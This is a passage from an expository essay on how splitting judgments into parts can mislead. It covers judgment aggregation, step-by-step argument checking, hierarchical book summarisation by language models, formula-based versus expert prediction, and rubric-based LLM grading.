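Every judge reasons correctly from their own views. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion, but goes free if the court votes directly on liability.

Voting on each claim separately can give a different answer from voting on the conclusion, even when the group is unanimous about the conclusion. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each thinks it worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different claim, so every claim has a two-to-one majority. A manager who put each claim to a majority vote would approve a sacrifice that all three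 oppose.

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, *P* and *Q*, along with "*P* and *Q*" and its denial. It places three conditions on the method for combining their judgments:

- The method must work for every possible set of individually rational views (universal domain).
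- It must not matter who holds which view (anonymity).
- It must treat every claim alike, so that the group's answer on a claim depends only on what the members think of that claim, and in the same way each time (systematicity).

No method that meets these conditions can guarantee a collective set of judgments that is complete, consistent and deductively closed. A set is complete if the group accepts each claim or its denial, and deductively closed if the group accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

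The court example shows why this holds for a group of three. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether the court accepts a proposition can depend only on how many judges support it. "Valid contract", "breach" and "not both" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the court rejects "not both", it must accept "both" to be complete, and therefore must accept "valid contract", which it has already rejected.

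Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls this the first of a long list of impossibility theorems. A group can avoid the problem only by giving something up. It can let one person decide, treat some claims as premises and vote only on those (if everyone agrees which they are), or require a larger majority. With *k* claims, the group's judgments will be consistent if it accepts only claims supported by more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members. For the three claims in the contract case, that means more than two-thirds, so all three judges would have to agree. They aren't unanimous on any of the claims, so the court would reach no judgment.

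List and Pettit's theorem is only partly comparable to splitting up a task, because it is about combining several people's opinions on the same questions, and none of those opinions has to be correct. If there was a valid contract and a breach, the defendant is liable, so correct yes-or-no answers to all three questions can't conflict. The theorem also doesn't cover degrees of confidence. It applies to a clerk who takes a vote on each subtask, but it doesn't show that one correct answer per subtask will lead to a contradiction.

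Correct answers can still lead to a wrong conclusion if the rule for combining them is bad, especially when the clerk asks for a yes or no and the worker has a probability. The author who was 90% sure of each of ten claims could correctly answer yes when asked whether each one was likely, but a clerk who concluded that all ten were probably true would be wrong. One can test a rule by trying it on invented cases with known answers, or by working out the conclusion by two routes, as the court could, and seeing whether they agree.

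### Checking the parts and checking the whole

An inspector who rechecked the clinic's reasons for keeping its old format, the ten soil tests and the three judges' reasoning would find no mistake in any of them. Checking each part more carefully would only make the clerk more confident in the wrong conclusion. Anyone who screens requests for possible harm faces the same limitation, because a harmful project may consist of requests that each look harmless.

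A check on the combined result can catch all of these errors, even if nobody knows which one to look for. The town could compare its costs with those of a neighbour that uses the new record format, or dig a trial foundation at the riverside site before paying for the whole building. If the result is disappointing, the clerk still has to find out why, by changing more than one thing at a time or by tracing what the findings have in common.

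Sometimes checking the whole takes too many resources or happens too late. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in most research, later experiments expose overconfident conclusions and let researchers correct them. A wrong safety assessment, however, could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. They suggest practising on problems with known answers, such as completed research projects or sets of past events that influenced each other. An agent could estimate how likely the events were to happen together, and researchers could compare its estimates with what happened.

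## What happened when parts were judged without sight of the whole?

Researchers have given real people jobs much like those of the clerk's invented hydrologist and accountant. In a 2020 experiment, judges saw only one step of an argument about what a film review said and had to say whether it held up. What a review says doesn't depend on why someone wants to know, so the judges' mistakes can't have come from not knowing a purpose. In a 2021 experiment, people judged summaries of parts of novels that they hadn't read. This is closer to the clinic, because what belongs in a summary depends on the rest of the book and on what the reader needs.

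### One step of an argument about a film

William Saunders and colleagues at Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* in January 2020. In each trial, an expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One claim was that the film "takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using a few subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert who had also read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

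The judges didn't see the review. Each gave a percentage probability. Some saw the claim with its subclaims and judged how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and judged how likely that subclaim was.

Ought turned these answers into a verdict with a weakest-link rule, under which a claim counts as true only if every step of its argument passes. At least four people judged each step. The researchers took the answer at a chosen percentile and passed the step if that answer was above a chosen threshold. Suppose four judges rate a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The 25th percentile is 17.5%, so with a threshold of 50% the step fails, and so does the claim. A low percentile gives more weight to skeptical judges, which suited Ought because it cared more about rejecting false claims than about accepting every true one.

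The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 judgments. Ought tested each argument in three versions. At depth 0 the judges saw only the claim, and at depth 1 they also saw quotations. Depth 2 added subclaims, and the arguments at that depth averaged just over four steps. At depth 0 the judges did no better than chance. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 claims right.

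Eleven claims passed at depth 2, and 10 of them were true (precision 0.91). But only 10 of the 24 true claims passed (recall 0.42). Of the 49 verdicts, 34 were right (accuracy 0.69). Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, to pass as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 0.8. It chose the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. With seven or eight answers per step, the 1st percentile is almost the lowest answer anyone gave, so one very low answer among the thirty or so about an argument could get the claim rejected. With the median and a threshold of 75%, precision fell to 0.60, recall to 0.25 and accuracy to 0.55.

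The settings mattered so much because judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Their answers still gave some indication of which claims were false, since nine of the false claims but only one of the true ones had a step whose 25th-percentile score was below 25%.

Ought hoped that breaking an argument into more, smaller steps would make it easier to judge. The results don't settle whether it does, since depth 1 had an accuracy of 0.65 at its own best settings, and some judges at depth 2 had more text to read. The experts were also Ought employees who knew the experiment's aim and chose claims that suited a two-level argument. Claims chosen by an outsider might well be harder to split.

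### Lost context or badly built arguments?

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. With these settings, 9 false claims passed (false positives) and 12 true claims failed (false negatives).

One false claim, slightly simplified, was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and other remarks in the review suggest as much, such as that one of them is a college graduate. If *S* is the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text, cases like this have the form

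*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6 but *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

A judge who sees only *q* and answers 60% has made no mistake. The opposing expert knew better but could reply only with quotations totaling up to 200 characters. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough, but other times the evidence was scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. A sentence in the expert's own words, saying that the activists had left school, would probably have settled the question.

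Far more often, in 8 of the 9 false positives, judges didn't notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Neither subclaim was that the politics caused the excitement, and in fact the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. A careful judge could have spotted this gap without the review, because the judge could see the claim and all the subclaims. But the opposing expert couldn't point it out, since a quotation can't show that something is missing.

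The clearest loss of context among the false negatives involved praise that was spread across a whole paragraph. One reviewer spends a paragraph on Ruth, a decent woman whom people treat badly all day. She deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, and then a stranger in a bar gives away the plot of the book she is reading. The paragraph makes the film sound good, but no single sentence says much about the film's quality, so an expert who wants to show that the reviewer liked it has nothing short to quote. Six of the 12 false negatives had indirect or ambiguous evidence of this kind. Ought expected larger arguments to help but hadn't tried them.

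Ought listed the causes of each mistake, so readers can check how often lost context was the only problem. Three false positives involved ambiguous or figurative quotations, but in all three Ought also found that the claim wasn't clearly false or that the opposing expert had chosen poor quotations. Six false negatives involved indirect evidence, and five of those also had a claim of doubtful truth or a badly built argument. Ought attributed only one of the 21 mistakes solely to evidence too indirect for a small argument. The examples show how lost context can mislead a careful judge, but the arguments had too many other faults for anyone to tell how often it would.

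### Summarising a book in pieces

In September 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to summarise whole novels with GPT-3, a language model that could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into about 200 pieces of some 600 tokens, and the model summarised each piece in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This process repeated until one summary covered the whole book, usually after three rounds of merging. The program cut every book the same way, so nobody had to decide how to divide the task.

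A page from the middle of a novel makes little sense on its own, so the model also received as many summaries of earlier parts as would fit. This helped more than giving it the earlier text itself, because too little of that text fitted. The added context came only from earlier in the book, so a summary of chapter 3 could not draw on chapter 20.

OpenAI paid labelers to write summaries and to choose the better of two that the model had written, and the model learned from both. The labelers had to judge a summary only against its direct input. For a piece of the book, the input was the text. At higher levels it was a set of shorter summaries, which the labelers didn't check against the book. If a character was engaged in a lower summary but had only agreed to dance in the book, a higher summary that repeated the mistake counted as accurate.

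Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower summaries as an aid and checking the original text when something looked wrong. They thought this might have stopped errors from building up. They chose the narrower rule because the model couldn't read enough text at once and the alternative would have complicated their software and made the labelers' work harder.

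The test used 40 of the most popular books of 2020. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, then rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were significantly worse than the human summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than summaries from any of the subtasks.

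Wu and colleagues found the drop unsurprising, because the final summary contains the errors from every level. The raters had also changed. People who have read the book can notice that its main event is missing from the summary, which people who have read only ten short summaries can't do if none of the ten mentions it. Part of the drop is probably due to this stricter test.

Training the model on the higher levels didn't improve the whole-book summaries. The researchers weren't sure why, but one possible reason is that the training signal got worse at higher levels. Labelers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

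The labelers most often complained that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. Many summaries also missed the point of the book, including one of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency. Some of these errors must be due to the weakness of a 2021 model, which might have made similar mistakes even if it could see the whole book at once.

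### A dance, a clue and a slow build-up

Wu and colleagues gave three examples of how splitting up a book can go wrong, some much easier to fix than others.

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. This is the same kind of mistake as taking the "brats" for schoolchildren, and it is the easiest to fix because the missing information is short and nearby. A longer passage or a note that the characters are at a dance would be enough.

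Mysteries are harder. Suppose chapter 2 of a detective story mentions that the gardener's boots are dry, and chapter 30 reveals that this proves his guilt. Whoever summarises chapter 2 has no reason to mention the boots, even after reading summaries of the earlier chapters. Labelers were also told to mark down summaries for including small details, so a summary that mentioned the boots would have scored lower than one that left them out. By the time the model reaches the last chapter, none of the summaries it can see mention the boots.

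The obvious remedy is to go back to chapter 2 and ask about the boots. Wu and colleagues tried something similar when they tested whether summaries could answer questions about books. They reran the whole procedure with the question added at every step, so that the model either answered it from the passage or passed on relevant information. By their own marking, the final text correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Another 8 were partly answered or possible to work out, compared with 12 for ordinary summaries. The trial was small, and summarising a whole book again for each question takes a lot of computation. Still, the result suggests that someone who sees only one part can pick out the right details once they know what the details are for.

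The last example is a theme in a novel, such as love or resentment, that builds up through many small details. As with the soil and drainage surveys, the details matter only together. A single cold glance is too minor for a chapter summary, so every summariser reasonably leaves such details out, and the summaries miss a major theme.

This is harder to repair than the mystery, because a reader who reaches the last chapter of a detective story at least learns what to look for. Nothing in the merged summaries would prompt anyone to go back and ask about resentment. Each summariser could be instructed to always report how the main characters feel about each other, even if nothing seems to have changed. That might preserve this theme, but only because someone had thought of it in advance. Wu and colleagues suggested that a model might learn to divide a book better than their fixed program did,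 but doubted that this would solve every such problem.

### Other ways to join the pieces

Language models could soon summarise books in pieces without special training, and researchers began to compare ways of combining the pieces. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested two methods with GPT-4 on 100 recently published books. One merged summaries of separate pieces, much as Wu and colleagues did. The other went through the book in order and kept updating a single summary, so the model always had a summary of the story so far.

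Merging produced more coherent summaries than updating did. The researchers had thought merging might make them less coherent, because the model would summarise later pieces without knowing what came before. Proofreaders who hadn't read the books marked every passage that confused them, 840 in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. In both, the most common fault was an omission, such as a "mysterious man" whom the summary never identified.

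Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of updating a summary. The model had more context when updating, but at each step it had to decide what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganise the whole summary, and a typical book took more than 40 steps. The proofreaders found the updated summaries more detailed in 83% of comparisons but slightly preferred the merged ones overall, by 54% to 44%.

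Claude 2 could read much more text at once, so it could summarize books in larger pieces. Each summary's score was the percentage of its sentences in which GPT-4 found no confusing fault. When the pieces grew from about 2,000 tokens to 88,000, Claude 2's score for updating rose from 78.6 to 90.9. But the smoother summaries left out important material from the beginning and middle of books. The summary of a novel about several generations of one family omitted the first generation's whole story. The score didn't reflect this loss because readers aren't confused by the absence of characters they have never heard of.

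Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried to fix the merging step. In ordinary merging, the model receives only the lower-level summaries, so it can't correct their mistakes. Ou and Lapata gave it passages from the original text, either alongside the summaries or instead of them. They tested this on long court documents and 194 books, and scored the merged summaries on how well the source text supported them and how well their facts matched those in an expert's summary. These are some of the results for books with the larger of their two models, Llama 3.1-70B.

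| What the model worked from | Support in the source text | Match with the expert's summary |
|---|---|---|
| The book in one pass, cut to fit | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| Lower summaries only | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Lower summaries and key sentences from the book | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Passages the model had cited, with no summaries | 78.4 | 21.8 |

Summaries made from passages alone were well supported by the text but overlapped much less with what the expert considered important. The researchers read these summaries and found that they often focused on casual dialogue or descriptions of scenes. Combining the passages with the lower-level summaries worked best, because the passages kept the details accurate and the lower-level summaries preserved a sense of the story.

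The researchers also checked every claim in the summaries of one novel. When the model had both summaries and key sentences, 73% of the claims were correct, compared with 59% with only summaries and 49% with only key sentences. One book is very little evidence, but the three conditions rank in the same order as in the expert-based scores. The check also shows the danger of judging a summary only against its direct input, since a summary of trivial passages can be perfectly faithful to them.

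### When the model can read the whole book

If splitting causes these losses, they should disappear once a model can read a whole book at once. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) has the best evidence on this, because its judges already knew the books. Each of the 14 people hired had read one or more of 26 new novels and other narratives. They checked 3,158 claims from summaries by five language models and commented on each summary as a whole.

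Three of the models summarised pieces of about 2,000 tokens and merged the results. GPT-4 Turbo took up to 100,000 tokens at a time and Claude 3 Opus up to 180,000, more than the average book. The readers marked 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful to the book. But GPT-4 Turbo, with much larger pieces, did no better than GPT-4 with small ones, at about 78% each. The models differ in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of piece size.

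Some problems were less common with larger pieces. Readers complained about the order of events in about a third of the summaries by the two models given large pieces, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, and in 46 to 62% of the others. The difference in omissions was less consistent. Readers said something important was missing from 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 81% of GPT-4 Turbo's, compared with 65 to 85% for the models given small pieces. All five models often left out key events, details and themes.

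At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the end of the book. In 2021, labelers had complained that GPT-3 concentrated on the earlier parts, so reading the whole book at once seems to have changed which part the model favoured without making it select material well.

Kim and colleagues also tested how much of a book a model needs to check one claim about it, a task close to the one Ought had given people. GPT-4 Turbo judged 723 claims with different amounts of evidence. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

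| Evidence | Score for faithful claims | Score for unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Quotations chosen by someone who had read the book | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Passages found by a search program | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| The entire book | 0.93 | 0.39 |

The quotations came from someone who knew the right answer, but they were much less useful than the whole book. Several readers explained why such quotations were hard to find. One could tell at once whether a book dealt with the scars of colonialism, but struggled to find a sentence that proved it. Another said that for claims about style and intent, "an accurate citation would be the whole book". Ought had the same problem with Ruth's bad day. Even with the whole book, GPT-4 Turbo was poor at recognising unfaithful claims, and Claude 3 Opus, the best of the judges, reached only 0.58.

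More recent work suggests that long texts remain difficult. *NexusSum* (2025), a paper on summarising long stories with several cooperating models, notes that models that can take in up to 200,000 tokens still have trouble keeping track of characters and staying coherent. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for detailed plot summaries of 25 classics, both from the full text and from memory, given only the title and author. The two models then judged which summaries were more complete.

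For most books, the summaries from the full text won easily. But the ones from memory usually won for *Ulysses*, and with some combinations of writer and judge, the judge strongly preferred them for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has nearly half a million words. The researchers read some of the summaries for these unusual cases and mostly agreed with the models' verdicts. They suggest that models overlook material in the middle of very long books. Gemini also tended to go through a book chapter by chapter even when it had the whole text, and some of its summaries of *The Divine Comedy*, which has many chapters, were incomplete.

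A model's memory of a classic presumably includes summaries and essays by readers who had decided what mattered in the book. If so, the result for *The Count of Monte Cristo* means that those readers' choices were sometimes more useful than the text itself. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The losses that remain when a model can read the whole text are mostly failures to choose well. A model that reads the whole chapter should have little trouble telling a dance from a proposal. But it still has to choose which of several thousand events belong in a two-page summary, and it often leaves out important ones even when it can read the whole book. The omissions in the 2021 summaries therefore can't all be due to splitting the books into parts.

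Checking a summary piece by piece doesn't reveal these omissions either. *LongNovel* (2026), a collection of summaries for testing how well models detect false statements, includes a method that uses Ought's weakest-link rule. A program divides the summary into short segments and matches each one to a part of the novel. The summary passes only if every segment is consistent with its part, so a summary of a detective story could pass without mentioning the murder.

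## Do overall judgments beat adding up scores for the parts?

Psychologists have been testing whether overall judgments beat adding up scores for the parts since the 1950s, and have mostly found evidence against it. Doctors, admissions tutors and managers often say they need to judge a patient, student or job applicant as a whole, because no list of scores can capture everything that matters. An experienced councillor might say the same about a clinic site.

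### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl opened the debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting how a person will turn out. In clinical prediction, an expert forms an overall view from the information about the person. In mechanical prediction, someone puts the information into a formula that works the same way in every case. The formula usually did at least as well as the expert. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl said that later studies had overwhelmingly agreed with the early ones, and that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician. In many of the others, the two methods did about equally well.

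In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 25 samples of job applicants, employees and students. They chose comparisons in which the experts had all the information the formula had, and often more. The table gives the correlation between each prediction and the actual outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect prediction. A formula fitted to one group partly reflects chance patterns in that group, so the last column estimates how well it would predict outcomes for a new group.

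| Outcome | Experts' overall judgment | Formula | Formula, next group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grades | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

On the strictest estimate, the experts matched the formula on two of the five outcomes and did worse on the other three. Before any correction, the formula did better in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with later achievement and the formula 0.54. Neither method predicts performance very well. The formula's correlation of 0.44 with job performance accounts for about 19% of the variation, and the experts' correlation of 0.28 for about 8%.

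### Equal weights and random weights

Fitting a formula takes data on how earlier cases turned out, which a town choosing its first clinic doesn't have. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, examined how much worse a formula does without fitted weights. He put every measure on a comparable scale, because a weight's effect depends on the measure's range. He then tried equal weights and 10,000 sets of random weights. In advance, he fixed only whether a higher score on each measure was a good or a bad sign.

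| What the judges predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

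The figures are average correlations. The 0.19 is less reliable than the rest because it covers only 23 of the 111 students. Random weights beat the average judge in all four rows, and equal weights beat fitted ones in three. According to Dawes, fitted weights need about 15 to 20 cases per measure before they predict better than equal weights for new people.

The weights matter so little because formulas that give each measure a weight with the same sign usually produce similar scores. Suppose *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated measures with the same spread. The correlation between *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* is still (2 + 2)/5 = 0.8.

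Adding up scores can work even when the attributes interact. In another experiment that Dawes reports, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, eccentricity and greyness. The true value was *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, where *i*, *j* and *k* are the three attributes, so the worth of each depended on the other two. People's estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with the true value, while a plain sum of the attributes had a correlation of 0.97. The sum does well because more of any attribute always raises the value, whatever the other two are. The evening bus and the late opening hours don't meet that condition. After costs, late opening loses the town €40,000 a year without a bus and gains it €50,000 with one, so a sum that always counts late opening as a gain, or always as a loss, is wrong in one of the two cases.

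### Good at reading, bad at combining

Dawes's explanation is that people, especially experts, are much better at choosing and reading information than at combining it. His best illustration is a 1972 study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Doctors recorded several features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

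Part of the trouble is that people don't stick to their own weights. An admissions tutor may give grades a lot of weight for one applicant and much less for the next, without a good reason. Researchers can measure this by working out the weights that best reproduce a judge's past decisions and then applying those weights to every case. If the judge has no insight beyond the formula, the judge's accuracy is

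*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ,

where *R*ₑ is the accuracy of the best formula, *G* is how closely the judge's average weights agree with that formula, and *R*ₛ is how consistently the judge applies them. With *R*ₑ = 0.6, *G* = 0.9 and *R*ₛ = 0.7, the judge's accuracy is 0.38. Applying the judge's own weights consistently raises it to 0.54.

Real judges show the same gap. The Illinois students' predictions of grades had an average correlation of 0.33 with actual grades, while formulas built from those predictions had an average correlation of 0.50. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and formulas built from their judgments were right 72% of the time. But after another researcher rescaled some financial ratios that had skewed distributions, most of the formulas were more accurate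 than the officers they were based on. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80% of the time.

Averaging the judgments of several experts can reduce inconsistency without a formula. Kuncel and colleagues expect the largest gains from this, because the experts' unsystematic errors partly cancel out.

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony propose another compromise in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Before anyone looks closely at the options, the decision makers list the few attributes that matter. They then have each attribute scored on its own evidence, as independently as possible, and discuss the overall verdict only after every score is in. At that point they may use their intuition. The delay guards against the halo effect, in which an early good impression raises later scores. For example, a planner who loves the view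 from the hill site may judge the bus journey to be shorter than it is.

Kahneman had tried something similar on Israeli army recruits in the 1950s. Interviewers scored six traits one at a time, then closed their eyes and gave an intuitive overall score. By his account, the overall score predicted performance about as well as the sum of the six scores, and both predicted it far better than the old free-form interviews. So an overall judgment may do little harm if it comes last. The protocol for company strategy is based mostly on interview research like this, because firms make too few big decisions to test it in the same way.

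### Who chose what to measure?

A defender of overall judgments can reply that all these formulas depended on human expertise. Someone who knew what a graduate school wants chose grades and test scores, knew that high ones are good, and decided to predict first-year grades. Dawes agrees entirely, and writes that a formula can't replace the expert in deciding what to look for.

All the accuracy of his random formulas came from the choice of measures and the plus or minus sign given to each. If he had drawn the signs at random too, every formula would have been exactly as likely as the same formula with all its signs reversed, and the correlations would have averaged zero.

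Those signs can change with the purpose. A busy main road counts in favor of a site for a clinic that patients must reach by bus, but against a site for a hospice. Kuncel and colleagues argue that formulas still work when jobs change, because accuracy holds up well unless a weight changes sign, which they say nobody has observed in selecting staff. Their argument helps an employer who wants roughly the same thing from managers every year, but not a clerk who reuses the clinic's scoring sheet for a hospice, because the weight for a busy road does change sign there.

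Dawes describes a case in which policymakers chose the criteria and experts rated the options. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Each side argued for or against particular bullets, with support from ballistics experts. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do. The policymakers cared about stopping an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three points. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The researchers found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

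The experts' part of this could be separated well from the value judgments, because the width of a wound doesn't depend on anyone's politics. The weights are harder to defend. Injury and risk to bystanders were almost the same measurement, so "equal" weights in effect counted harm twice and stopping power once. Eight bullets were left after removing every one that another bullet beat outright, and choosing among those eight required a tradeoff. Dawes's finding that weights hardly matter is about prediction and doesn't apply to a disagreement about values. Later grades can show whether equal weights work for students, but no later measurement could show that Denver had struck the right balance between the safety of officers and the safety of suspects.

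The studies compare ways of combining measures that somebody had already chosen. They are good evidence that a town can apply its purpose by having different people score different attributes and adding up the scores with a fixed rule. They don't test whether someone who didn't know the purpose could have picked the attributes.

### The professor's broken leg

Meehl himself gave the standard example of a fact that should override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should change the prediction without waiting for a study of how broken legs affect cinema attendance. The broken leg is decisive only because we are predicting whether he will go to the cinema, and it would matter little if we were predicting whether he will read a book tonight. A worker who knew only the instruction "record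 anything unusual about the professor" might report the leg, but couldn't tell that it should override the formula.

Experts often use this example to defend their exceptions, but they make too many of them. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that clinicians who were free to override a formula overturned more correct conclusions than wrong ones. Kuncel and colleagues report that when a judge gives one item extra weight for a particular person, it is typically a mistake, and that judges' insights beyond the formula usually add little or nothing.

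These are averages, and a fact that turns up once in a thousand cases would barely change a correlation, however important it was in that case. So the studies are evidence against making frequent exceptions but provide little evidence about rare ones. A broken leg also differs from most hunches because anyone can verify it and its effect is nearly certain. The clerk could let workers stop the process for facts of that kind, such as a landslide on the hill site, and record each exception to see how often it was right. Kuncel and colleagues suggest also recording the reasons and limiting how far an expert may adjust a formula's score.

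People seem to forgive their own errors more easily than a formula's. A hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though, as Dawes notes, nobody had ever found a clinician who did better.

### Do language models add up their own scores?

AI developers now use language models to grade the work of other language models, often with a list of criteria called a rubric. Malaquias (2026), in *Prosa*, argues that a single overall score forces the judge to combine many considerations into one number, which makes the score hard to reproduce and its reasons hard to see. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites halo effects as another reason to have the model judge one criterion at a time.

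Many models give both kinds of score at once, several for the attributes and one overall, and it is natural to assume that the second comes from the first. Bhat and Varma (2026), in *What makes the whole?*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this with four models marking summaries, dialogues and essays. They asked

- whether the attribute scores are enough to reconstruct the overall score;
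- whether the weights this implies are stable and resemble people's;
- whether the attribute scores help to diagnose what is wrong with a text;
- whether the scores respond when someone deliberately makes one trait of a text worse.

The models easily passed the first test, since their attribute scores explained between 76% and 93% of the variation in their overall scores. But the order in which they ranked the traits by importance was almost unrelated to the human order. Agreement ranged from −0.07 to 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The deliberate damage showed that scores can be consistent with each other without measuring the traits they are named after. The structure of the rubric explained 17 times as much of the variation in how scores combined as the choice of model did.

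A halo effect could produce this pattern. A model that first gives an overall score of 4 out of 5 and then gives every attribute a 4 would pass the first test perfectly, but the attribute scores would only copy the overall score, so adding them up would gain nothing. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) also checks for the opposite fault by measuring how much of a judge's verdict its own marking scheme leaves unexplained.

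### Adding up a rubric or judging it whole

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in training, where a model learns to give answers that score well. For each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, a stronger model wrote a rubric, usually with a good reference answer to consult. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The full correction is 780 milliequivalents, but giving it all at once is risky, so one criterion is that the answer recommends about 150 over the first four hours. Writing that criterion required knowing what a safe treatment was, but someone with no medical training can check whether an answer meets it.

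In the first method, a judge model checks each criterion separately, and the score is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding known pitfalls. In the second method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The second method did best overall, which looks like the reverse of the finding about human experts.

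Adding up scores can favour a worse answer, as the bicarbonate rubric shows. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that total 5.3. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion scores 4.3/5.3, or 81%. An answer with the right dose, the right formula, the reason for caution and the warning, but without the three remaining details, scores 3.6/5.3, or 68%. Training on these scores would favour the answer with the wrong dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, because easy criteria make up for a critical one, and tests groups of criteria that count only if the answer meets all of them. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) also treats the rule for combining scores as a separate choice from the weights. Choosing which criteria must all be met requires knowing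 the answer's purpose, because it means deciding what would make the answer a failure.

The whole-rubric judge also had a lot of help. In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues used an overall mark throughout and varied only the information they gave the judge. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors.

| What the judge had during training | Score on HealthBench |
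|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In a separate test, the score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, when the labels marking criteria as essential or optional were removed. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each question. Much as Dawes found, choosing the right criteria mattered a lot and how they were weighted mattered very little. However, the average could easily hide a few questions where one missing item ruined the answer.

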